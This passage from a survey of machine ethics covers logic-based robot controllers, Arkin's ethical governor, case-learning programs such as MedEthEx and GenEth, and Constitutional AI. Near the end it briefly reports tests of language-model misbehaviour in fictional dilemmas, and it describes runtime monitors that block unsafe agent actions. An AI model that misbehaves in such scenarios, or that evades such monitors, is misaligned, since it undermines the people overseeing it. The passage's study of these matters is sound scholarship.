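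Chisholm's paradox also remains after the change, because Horty's logic contains the principles of the standard system. The four sentences about the file, written in the same form, still produce a contradiction. Horty's separate treatment of conditional obligations can avoid this by ranking an agent's options on the assumption that some condition holds, such as the file having gone.

### Robots in an intensive care unit

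Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wanted to control robots with deontic logic. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". They also wanted proof that robots would carry out all their obligations, except where these conflicted.

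People first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, and translate it into formulas. They add general truths, such as that "later than" is transitive, and local facts, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A theorem prover then looks for proofs that people can follow. If it cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and human overseers decide.

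The example is set in the year 2020, in an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. It could end her life support to obtain organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay his expensive medication to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four rival codes and ranked the four possible outcomes. The best is that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets his medication on time. They then asked whether each code implied the best outcome:

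| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh code for one robot | The first robot ends life support | No |
| Harsh code for both | The first ends life support and the second delays the medication | No |
| Humane code for one robot | The second robot does not delay the medication | No |
| Humane code for both | The second does not delay the medication and the first does not end life support | Yes |

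The successful proof assumes that the humane code for both robots is in force. Under this code, the first robot ought to maintain life support, and the second ought to deliver the medication on time. Since the robots do what they ought to do, both patients get their treatment, which is the best outcome. The humane code for one robot does not guarantee this outcome because it leaves the first robot free to end life support.

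The third step of the proof assumes that the robots do what they ought. Bringsjord and colleagues call this assumption "natural and key", and it covers especially "stringent" obligations. They had a working implementation of the logic, but the proof shows only that robots that obey this ethical code would produce a good result. An engineer would still have to show that the robots' software complies with the code, perhaps by model checking. The example also does not test the main proposal, since neither robot has to prove that an action is permissible before taking it.

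People did almost all the ethically difficult work in the example. They wrote the codes, listed the two doubtful actions and decided which outcome was best. The prover only found the gap in the humane code for one robot. Anyone can see this gap in a code with one rule, but a prover might find gaps that people had missed in a code with thousands of rules.

### A Kantian machine

The philosopher Thomas Powers hoped to have the machine do more of the moral reasoning. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on a principle, or maxim, that they could will everyone to follow. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers considered a machine that would test a maxim for consistency by rewriting it as a law for everyone, adding that law to its knowledge base and checking for a contradiction.

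Kant's own example of a lying promise shows what the test needs. The maxim is "When I need money, I will get it by making a promise that I do not mean to keep." The universal version has everyone who needs money getting it this way. To find a contradiction, the machine needs at least two more facts:

- If everyone in need makes lying promises, nobody believes such promises.
- A promise gets somebody money only if another person believes it.

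From these facts and the fact that somebody needs money, the machine can prove both that people get money by making lying promises and that they don't, so it classifies the maxim as forbidden. Without the first fact, it finds no contradiction and permits the lie. Powers proposed supplying "buttressing" rules of this kind because the test might otherwise be vacuous, but whoever writes them largely determines which maxims fail.

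The result also depends on how the machine describes its intended action. A maxim about what one named person does on one particular afternoon hardly changes when the machine extends it to everyone, so almost any action can pass if the description is narrow enough. This old objection to Kant is more serious for a machine, because a person with ordinary good sense would notice that the description was an evasion.

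A year later, Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* compared three readings of the categorical imperative. In the simplest, the machine deduces what to do from the facts. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. The third treats moral deliberation as similar to revising one's beliefs, so a maxim has to cohere with what the agent already accepts. The second and third are closer to how people think, but they give up some of the certainty that made deduction attractive.

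Powers did not expect the machine to be a full moral agent. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011 reprint) calls the aim a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and adds that a great many people may do no better.

### Trolley problems as programs

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), Pereira and Saptawijaya were unsure whether anyone had turned Powers's proposal into a working program. They ran their own system on six versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one.

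The program applies the principle of double effect, which permits harm foreseen as a side effect of doing a greater good but forbids harm intended as a means to it. It works out the consequences of each available action, rules out actions that involve intentional killing, and picks the remaining action that leads to the fewest deaths.

| Case | How the five could be saved | Killing labelled intentional? | Program's choice |
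|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Divert the trolley onto a track where a man is standing | No | Divert |
| Footbridge | Push a heavy man into its path | Yes | Do nothing |
| Loop track | Divert it onto a loop, where a man's body slows it | Yes | Do nothing |
| Man in front | Divert it into a heavy object with a man in front | No | Divert |
| Drop man | Use a switch to drop a heavy man into its path | Yes | Do nothing |
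| Collapse bridge | Use a switch to drop a bridge, with a man on it, into its path | No | Drop the bridge |

All six of the program's choices match the judgements most people gave in experiments. When Pereira and Saptawijaya put a rock beside the man on the footbridge, the program chose to push the rock.

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote rules for each case that specified which killings were intentional, so the program did not have to discover this itself. In the footbridge program, for example, saving the five counts as an intentional killing if the object that stops the trolley is human. This is a reasonable way to express "harm as a means", but it requires someone to work out beforehand what makes the cases different. The match with public opinion therefore shows that the principle can be written as a consistent program, but gives little evidence about whether a program could recognise intention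 in a situation nobody had prepared.

Logic made the disagreement over the loop case precise but did not help settle it, since the program's decision depended on how Pereira and Saptawijaya defined intentional killing. Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley in this case. Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect explains why by distinguishing an act done *in order* to hit the man from one done *because* it will hit him. Pereira and Saptawijaya adopted her principle by changing their definition so that it covered pushing a man onto an empty loop but not diverting the trolley towards a man who was already there. The program then diverted the trolley.

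In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a richer logic that can state what an agent believes and intends. The system can therefore reason about intention instead of treating it as a label on the outcome, but somebody still has to specify what the agent intends and how good or bad each effect is.

### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied logical rules to robots that would kill people. With funding from the US Army Research Office, they designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the part that carries them out, much like the governors of the electronic fish market, but it blocks shots rather than messages.

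When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor first turns data from sensors and other sources into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then applies three tests:

1. If any active prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. One example forbids an attack if the robot has identified the target but the target is close to a cultural landmark.
2. If no active rule obliges the robot to use force, it also blocks the attack. Permission alone is not enough.
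3. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to the surroundings. It blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the target's military importance.

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement. Two people must authorize any change to the stored laws of war. The robot does nothing by default, so it holds its fire if an obligation is missing. A missing prohibition is more dangerous, because the governor will not block an attack that no written rule forbids.

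Before Arkin's governor can operate, people must translate the law into formulas, define "close", and set the amount of harm that each kind of target justifies. The robot must also identify potential targets correctly. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that Arkin's group assumed accurate identification and that its case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. The case studies therefore tested how the governor used correct information, but not whether a robot could obtain it in battle.

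Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and Arkin's best-known critic, argued that robots could not reliably tell fighters from civilians. Sensors may detect a person or a rifle, but the difference between a fighter and a frightened civilian often lies in what the person is doing and why. Arkin's design allows the robot to attack only if its confidence in its target exceeds a threshold, which helps only if that confidence is realistic. Suppose that the robot's classifier recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, about half of the people it identifies as fighters will be civilians, and the governor will be applying its rules to false information, even if it applies them correctly.

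Sharkey also argued that no one knows how to calculate proportionality, which the laws of war leave to a commander's judgement. The governor has to compare expected harm with military value. Assigning numbers to both makes this possible but does not ensure that the numbers are accurate.

Arkin replied that robots need only behave better than soldiers. He cited a US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and argued that a robot would not act from fear or revenge. This is a fair standard, but nobody had measured how often a robot with a governor would attack the wrong person in real fighting. The governor's design is easier to defend where mistakes do less harm. Arkin's group later adapted it to watch conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and to step in if, for example, someone raised their voice.

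### What a proof depends on

Arkin's problem with perception affects all these systems. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) note that a robot has to turn continuous sensor readings into discrete statements, that there are many ways to do this, and that an abstract term such as "harm" must be reduced to a single interpretation. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods to produce the statements or relied on an outside source. They proposed giving each morally relevant feature its own specialist module and using logic only for the final decision. A simulator can predict collisions, for instance, but is of little use for judging a threat to someone's freedom. This division makes the problem more manageable but does not guarantee that the modules are right.

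Even an accurate robot will not know everything. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, so a robot that has proved it may give a prescribed drug can still prove it after learning that the patient is allergic. To prevent this, the programmer has to write every exception into the rule. Nonmonotonic logic avoids this by letting the robot assume that the patient has no allergy unless it can prove otherwise. Pereira and Saptawijaya used this kind of reasoning. It lets the robot act without complete information, but the permission then depends partly on what the robot doesn't know. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs argues that even simple ethical rules are hard for a robot to follow, because it must work out which consequences matter and what other people are thinking.

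Bringsjord and colleagues handled incomplete knowledge more cautiously, by having the robot stop and ask its overseers. This works if stopping is safe, but a robot that waits because it cannot prove it may give pain relief leaves the patient in pain, as Friday left people waiting in a meeting room. Letting the robot do anything it cannot prove forbidden would avoid the delay but permit every harm that the code's writers had overlooked.

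Rules can also conflict, which the standard system does not allow. Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that, because of Chisholm's paradox, their method did not yet cover people who fail in their duties, but they replied that suitable logics existed and that they were working to automate them. Other designers rank the rules, as in BOID, or weigh prima facie duties against one another. A later system called ETHAN chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft when every plan breaks some rule, using a ranking of ethical principles that depends on the circumstances. Its designers used model checking to prove that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if the alternatives are worse. The proof does not cover the planner, which ETHAN relies on to identify correctly which principles each plan would violate.

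Bringsjord and colleagues were least worried by the objection that proofs would take too long to find. They estimated that a code and its background facts would come to no more than four million formulas, which existing provers could search fast enough, and they expected provers to improve. But the difficulty also depends on the logic. The logic in the hospital example is decidable, so a prover can always reach an answer. Asimov's First Law needs a more expressive logic, because it refers to every robot, every human and every state of affairs that might injure a human. In such a logic, a prover may search forever for a proof that does not exist. A robot that acts only on proofs will then do nothing, and it may not detect in time that it should have asked for help.

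Bringsjord and colleagues defended the approach by comparing it with testing. Engineers who test a robot learn how it behaved in the tests, but it may behave differently afterwards, whereas a proof holds in every case where its assumptions hold. They also recommended against using robots for life-or-death decisions where experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English. This advice is sensible, but it implies that logic cannot help until people have agreed on what they want and put it into words.

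### Language models that write the formulas

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues had to translate ethical codes into formulas by hand. Language models can now do much of this translation, and they can also describe a situation in terms that a theorem prover accepts.

An early proposal to combine learning and logic for this purpose was *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson. They proposed stating ethical principles in modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility, and using observation and machine learning to establish the facts to which the principles apply. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald 2022) describes their principles as a version of Kantian ethics that requires machines to respect universalisation and autonomy. Powers's "buttressing" facts could then come from data instead of a programmer, although people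 would still supply the principles.

Amazon made a commercial product of this kind generally available in August 2025. Its Automated Reasoning checks use language models to turn a company's policy document into logical rules, which a person can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or needs further assumptions. Amazon says the checks are up to 99% accurate. The solver's deductions are as reliable as any proof, so the remaining errors are mostly in translation, as when a language model translates "may" as "must" and the solver checks a different claim from the one in the text.

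Other hybrids control what a model does, as Arkin's governor was meant to. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, introduced a small language for writing rules about agents built on language models. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. A rule might require the user's approval before an agent runs a command that deletes files. In tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all the hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each check took milliseconds because it evaluated a few conditions instead of searching for a proof.

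Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of what these rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only about 71% of the hazards. The rules were sensible for the dangers they covered but left out others, as rules written by people do.

*ShieldAgent* (2025), by Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li, handles uncertainty less strictly. It extracts rules from policy documents, weights them, and calculates the probability that an action is safe. It caught about 90% of violations in its tests. Weighted rules can accommodate a doubtful observation or a conflict that would produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic. However, they don't provide the guarantee that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted, because an action that is probably safe may still be forbidden.

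## Learning ethics from cases and weighing duties

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind their judgement. A theorem prover needs an explicit rule, so from the mid-1990s some researchers built programs that started from examples instead.

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach gave two approaches to building moral machines their usual names, top-down and bottom-up. In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory or code and devise algorithms that apply it, as Bringsjord's group did with deontic logic. In a bottom-up design, the machine is given no theory and acquires its standards from experience, such as examples of good conduct or rewards for it. Top-down designs have trouble with conflicting rules and vague words, while a machine built bottom-up may learn the wrong lesson, and its designers may struggle to find out what it has learned.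 Allen and colleagues expected a capable moral machine to need both approaches, and compared such hybrids to Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people form their character by practice but can also reason about it. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, later proposed fitting moral decisions into a general model of human cognition.

Most of the working programs were also hybrids. People supplied the moral concepts, and the program worked out how they applied to cases.

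### Comparing two dilemmas

Truth-Teller, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) modelled it partly on how lawyers argue from precedent and partly on casuistry, an old method of practical ethics that settles a hard case by comparing it with clear ones.

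In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. In the other case, Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months too old. Truth-Teller could not read these stories, so a person had to encode each one as a network showing who must decide, who would hear the truth, who else would be affected, how these people were related, and what reasons supported each action. The program had about 80 kinds of relationship and sorted all reasons into four families: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

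It then worked in four phases:

1. **Alignment.** The program matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. Both reasons belong to the fairness family, so they match. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. **Qualification.** It labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, and whether the reason is altruistic and principled. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case, because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the opposing teams.
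3. **Marshalling.** It selects the similarities and differences that matter for this kind of comparison.
4. **Interpretation.** It writes them up in English.

The resulting text listed one respect in which Victor had the stronger reason to be honest and several in which Terry did, but did not decide between them. When the program compared Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his next victim, it did not rank them at all. It reported that the cases were hard to compare because a life was at stake in only one of them.

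In one odd argument, the program counted one of Victor's reasons for being honest, that it might win him the client's goodwill, against the case for telling the truth. This selfish motive may make Victor less admirable, but it does not weaken his client's right to know.

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade texts written by the program and by people. The ethicists graded each text out of 10, as they would grade an undergraduate's short answer. They knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones.

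| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, on random pairs of cases | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

A law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics wrote the two human texts. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison, and that the human and program texts did not cover the same pairs of cases. Several ethicists complained that Truth-Teller's texts included no "what if" questions, such as whether Victor could bring in a more experienced colleague.

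### Finding the relevant precedent

Truth-Teller compared the two cases it was given, but someone with a new problem first has to find cases worth comparing. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) described a second program, SIROCCO, that found such cases for engineers. A board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers publishes opinions on ethical cases, and each opinion cites provisions of the society's code and often earlier cases.

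In one of these cases, an engineer inspects an apartment building for the owner's lawyer and finds structural defects that endanger the tenants. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential. The code requires engineers, in general terms, both to protect public safety and to keep clients' secrets. The board connects these provisions to the facts and concludes that the engineer had to report the danger. McLaren proposed that when nobody can define a principle adequately in words, a collection of such connections defines it "extensionally", by the cases it covers.

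A person encoded the events of each case in order, in a restricted language, along with the links the board had drawn between facts and provisions. Given a new case, SIROCCO first quickly selected old cases with similar kinds of events. It then compared the best candidates in detail, matching people and sequences of events, and used the links in the matching cases to suggest provisions and precedents. As with Truth-Teller, the user decided the verdict.

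McLaren tested the value of the links by removing them. The full program predicted the relevant provisions and cases better than both the version without links and a program that searched the text of the opinions, but it still did worse than the ethics board. This kind of test, called an ablation, is better evidence than Truth-Teller's grades because it shows which part of the design made the difference.

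In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren wrote that he avoided formal proof because ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction and there is no general agreement on which theory is best. Both programs avoided these problems by not making decisions, so they could help a person think but could not control a robot.

### Adding up pleasure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted programs that reached a verdict. They began with the theory that looked easiest to compute, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how their program Jeremy worked. For each action, the user lists the people affected, rates each person's pleasure from −2 to 2, and chooses a likelihood, which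 the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy then computes

net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (pleasure × likelihood)

and recommends the action with the highest total.

The calculation is impartial and rarely hard, but most ethicists reject some of its results. Suppose an action is very likely to make one person miserable and very likely to please five others slightly. Its score is 5 × 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 2.4, so Jeremy ranks it above doing nothing, which scores 0. The scale adds to the problem because it stops at −2, so agony counts for only twice as much as mild displeasure. The program also has no way to record that the one person had a right to be left alone.

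The trio turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier one overrides it. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, not doing harm, and improving oneself. Ross offered only intuition as a way to choose between them when they conflict. In W.D., the program named after him, the user scored each action on every duty, and the program multiplied the scores by weights and added them up. If the user disagreed with the result, the program adjusted the weights.

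Anderson and colleagues soon decided that fixed weights could not represent how duties interact, and the cases they used for their next program, MedEthEx, show why.

### A patient refuses an antibiotic

MedEthEx advised on a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on this choice: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

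In the first training case, an infection is likely to kill a patient, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists scored the two actions as follows:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Accept minus try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +2 | +3 |

The ethicists judged that the worker should accept the refusal, because it was fully autonomous and concerned the patient's own body. In another training case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer. Trying again to change his mind scores 2 points better than accepting his refusal on avoiding harm, 2 better on doing good, and 2 worse on respecting autonomy. The ethicists judged that the worker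 should try again.

No set of fixed weights fits both verdicts. Let n, b and a be the weights of preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, and the chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a. Doubling the second gives 4n + 4b > 4a, so 3a would have to exceed 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. The ethicists treated a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, whatever was at stake. A weighted sum cannot do this and also let moderate harm outweigh a less autonomous refusal.

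### The learned principle

Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. MedEthEx learned when one action "supersedes" another, meaning it is ethically preferable. It received four cases with the right answer, and four wrong answers made by swapping the two actions. It started from the hypothesis that every action supersedes every other, then narrowed this hypothesis until it covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

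The result was four clauses. The first action is preferable if its lead over the second meets every condition in at least one row:

| Clause | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

In the antibiotic case, accepting leads by 3 on autonomy, so it meets clause 1. Trying again has a lead of −3 on autonomy, which is too low to meet any clause. MedEthEx therefore advises the worker to accept.

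If the same patient refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour that it is unsafe, his refusal is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. Trying again now scores 4, 4 and −2 relative to accepting. That satisfies clauses 3 and 4, while accepting satisfies none, so the one-point change in autonomy switches the advice to trying again.

In plain English, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this principle before. It is consistent with Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good.

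The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the principle matched the ethicists' answer in all 14 that MedEthEx had not been trained on. This is less impressive than it sounds, because eight of those 14 answers follow from one well-chosen training example, the antibiotic case. The 18 cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy, so the refusal is fully autonomous in nine of them. The antibiotic case is one of these nine and settles the other eight, because if autonomy prevails when a life is at stake, it also prevails when less is.

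### A robot with a pill

The Andersons started with an adviser partly because people would accept it more readily than a machine that acted for itself. Their next system, EthEl, did act for itself, reminding elderly patients to take their medicine and telling an overseer, usually a doctor, if they refused. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) described a version for Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to the patient, bring the medicine, speak, and email the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

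The overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much good it should do, and how many hours each effect takes. The robot's duty scores change as time passes. Suppose the possible harm from missing a dose rises steadily to a score of 2 over four hours. After one hour, notifying the overseer scores +0.5 for preventing harm and not notifying scores −0.5. The difference is 1, which is the threshold in clause 3, so the robot sends the email. If the medicine does only a little good and prevents no harm, the difference never reaches a threshold, and the robot accepts the refusal.

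EthEl's designers could reuse the principle from MedEthEx because they treated notifying a doctor as equivalent to asking the patient again. The analogy is imperfect because an email tells someone else about the refusal. The robot's principle, as Anderson and Anderson state it, also omits the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. The robot would report the man who refused antibiotics on religious grounds, though MedEthEx treated his refusal as final. He could still refuse the medicine, but his reasons would carry less weight than the ethicists gave them.

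### Who supplies the answers?

Ethicists supplied both the verdicts from which MedEthEx learned and the scores, so a critic can say that the program only returned what they had put in. Much of the moral judgement lies in the scores, and little remains to decide once they are fixed. Someone has to decide, for example, that a refusal based on religious conviction is fully autonomous but one based on a false belief about cancer is not, and a philosopher could dispute this. Even the check on the 14 other cases used the opinions of two bioethicists and the project's own philosopher.

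The Andersons replied that ethics has always worked this way. They cited John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people draw a principle from cases they are sure of, test it on others, and revise either the principle or their judgment of a case, whichever seems less secure. Their later program, GenEth, helps with this revision. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that if an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a duty that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale.

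Experts often contradict themselves, and a program that makes them notice is useful even if it contains nothing they don't already know. This is a good answer to the charge that the exercise is pointless, but it does not show that the program's verdicts are right. Anderson and Anderson did not claim to settle disputed questions, and they thought machines should make no decisions where ethicists disagree.

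A learned principle can also fit all its training cases and still contradict itself in a new one. From six cases, GenEth learned a principle for when a car should take over from its driver. One clause makes an action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better, regardless of anything else. Another makes an action preferable if it better prevents imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the first clause makes staying in the lane preferable and the second makes swerving preferable. Training did not expose this conflict because none of the six cases set the two duties against each other. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the principle, and because its clauses are readable, a person can find the fault before the car is used.

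They tested GenEth with 28 questions in four areas, including driving and search and rescue. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of them (88%) agreed with the program. But 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%), though a majority still agreed with the program on every question. The ethicists disagreed with it most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma the project had started with.

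### A network without principles

The learned clauses rest on the assumption that moral judgement follows principles, even if nobody has written them down. Particularist philosophers deny this, since a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, tested how well a machine could classify moral cases without principles. He trained a small neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing the other to die. Each description included a motive, such as self-defence or revenge, and the consequences. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed a description piece by piece and kept a trace of the earlier pieces. It then classified the action as acceptable or unacceptable.

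After training, the network gave plausible answers to a variety of cases it had not seen, although nobody had given it a rule such as "killing in self-defence is acceptable". This supports one particularist claim, that a system can classify cases without consulting explicit principles. The network may still have learned something like a principle, because regularities in the training cases could have shaped its connections in ways that amount to one.

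Guarini himself concluded, in work published in 2006, that principles are needed for revising earlier judgements, which people sometimes do by asking what relevant difference there is between two similar cases. His network could not re-examine its training cases, so if a designer had labelled one wrongly, it would learn the mistake, and only a person who noticed could correct it. The network also could not give reasons for its answers, whereas MedEthEx could cite a clause.

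### Rules and analogies together

Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues at Northwestern University presented MoralDM in 2008. They wanted to predict what people would choose, whether or not the choice was right. In one of their scenarios, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most people in a psychological experiment would not divert it.

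The program took in the story in simplified English, which left its designers less room to adjust the input to get the answer they wanted. It then used two methods:

- **Rules.** If the choice involves no protected value, meaning something that people refuse to trade, the program picks the action with the best outcome. If it does involve one, such as human life, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers and prefers inaction to action. In the convoy case, it leaves the trucks on their way.
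- **Analogy.** The program looks for a solved case with the same structure of actions and consequences, and makes the corresponding choice.

If the two methods disagreed, the rules prevailed, and if the rules gave no answer, the program relied on the analogy.

Dehghani and colleagues ran MoralDM on eight scenarios from published experiments, and it made the same choice as the majority of participants in all eight. The rule about protected values came from the same line of psychological research as the scenarios, so the match mainly shows that the researchers had stated the theory precisely enough to run as a program. It is more informative that MoralDM's analogies improved as the researchers added solved cases, because this did not require anyone to write a new rule.

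### Teaching values to language models

In 2005, as Anderson and Anderson recount, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University suggested that a program could search the web for what people had considered acceptable and use statistics to answer new questions. Of the proposals from this period, theirs most resembles today's practice. A language model begins in much the same way, by learning to predict enormous amounts of human text, including the patterns of moral opinion in it. In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues built Delphi by further training a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements. It answered many everyday questions sensibly, but it approved of committing genocide when the question added that this would make everybody happy. The phrase about happiness seems to have outweighed the act, much as Jeremy's sum can outweigh a person's rights.

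Developers now usually combine examples with written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of principles, then trained it on the improved versions. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices guided further training. This is a hybrid in Allen, Smit and Wallach's sense, but unlike MedEthEx's clauses, the principles are not consulted when the finished model acts and influence it only through training.

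The resulting models give much better moral advice than Truth-Teller did. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a study in which ethics experts rated AI advice very highly without knowing its source. In a second study of nearly 650 people, 72% of those who had read only the dilemma said they would not prefer an AI's advice, compared with 53% of those who also read a human answer and an AI answer, labelled as such.

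In the Andersons' programs, a principle that produced advice in one system controlled actions in the next. A language model can give good advice and still act badly, so its advice is weaker evidence of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the connection between advice and conduct. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

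Training directly on cases like those in the test, by contrast, improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Like MedEthEx with its 18 cases, a model trained this way has answers for the situations its teachers chose but may have no reliable ones for others. The advice and documents may have carried over better because they contained reasons, which apply to more situations than a verdict on a single case does. The result does not establish that the model adopted those reasons as its own.

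Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less encouraging that December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it counts against treating their best result as typical. Narrow learning is also harder to detect in a language model than in GenEth, because a reader can find GenEth's faulty lane-keeping clause in a minute, while a developer has to think of the situation in which the language model will go wrong and test it there.

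## Whether a program can be a moral agent, and who answers for it

When a language model or a program like GenEth goes wrong, its developers correct it, but they do not usually blame it as they would a person who knew better. A moral agent is a being that others can fairly hold to moral standards, while a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. If machines cannot be moral agents, some person has to answer for the harm they do, and people may also have duties towards machines if machines can be moral patients.

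### Moor's four kinds

The American philosopher James Moor thought that machines could be ethical in several senses, which people tended to run together. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009), he explained a classification that he had first published three years earlier:

| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this | A robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders |
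| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or honesty into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to varied situations | Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

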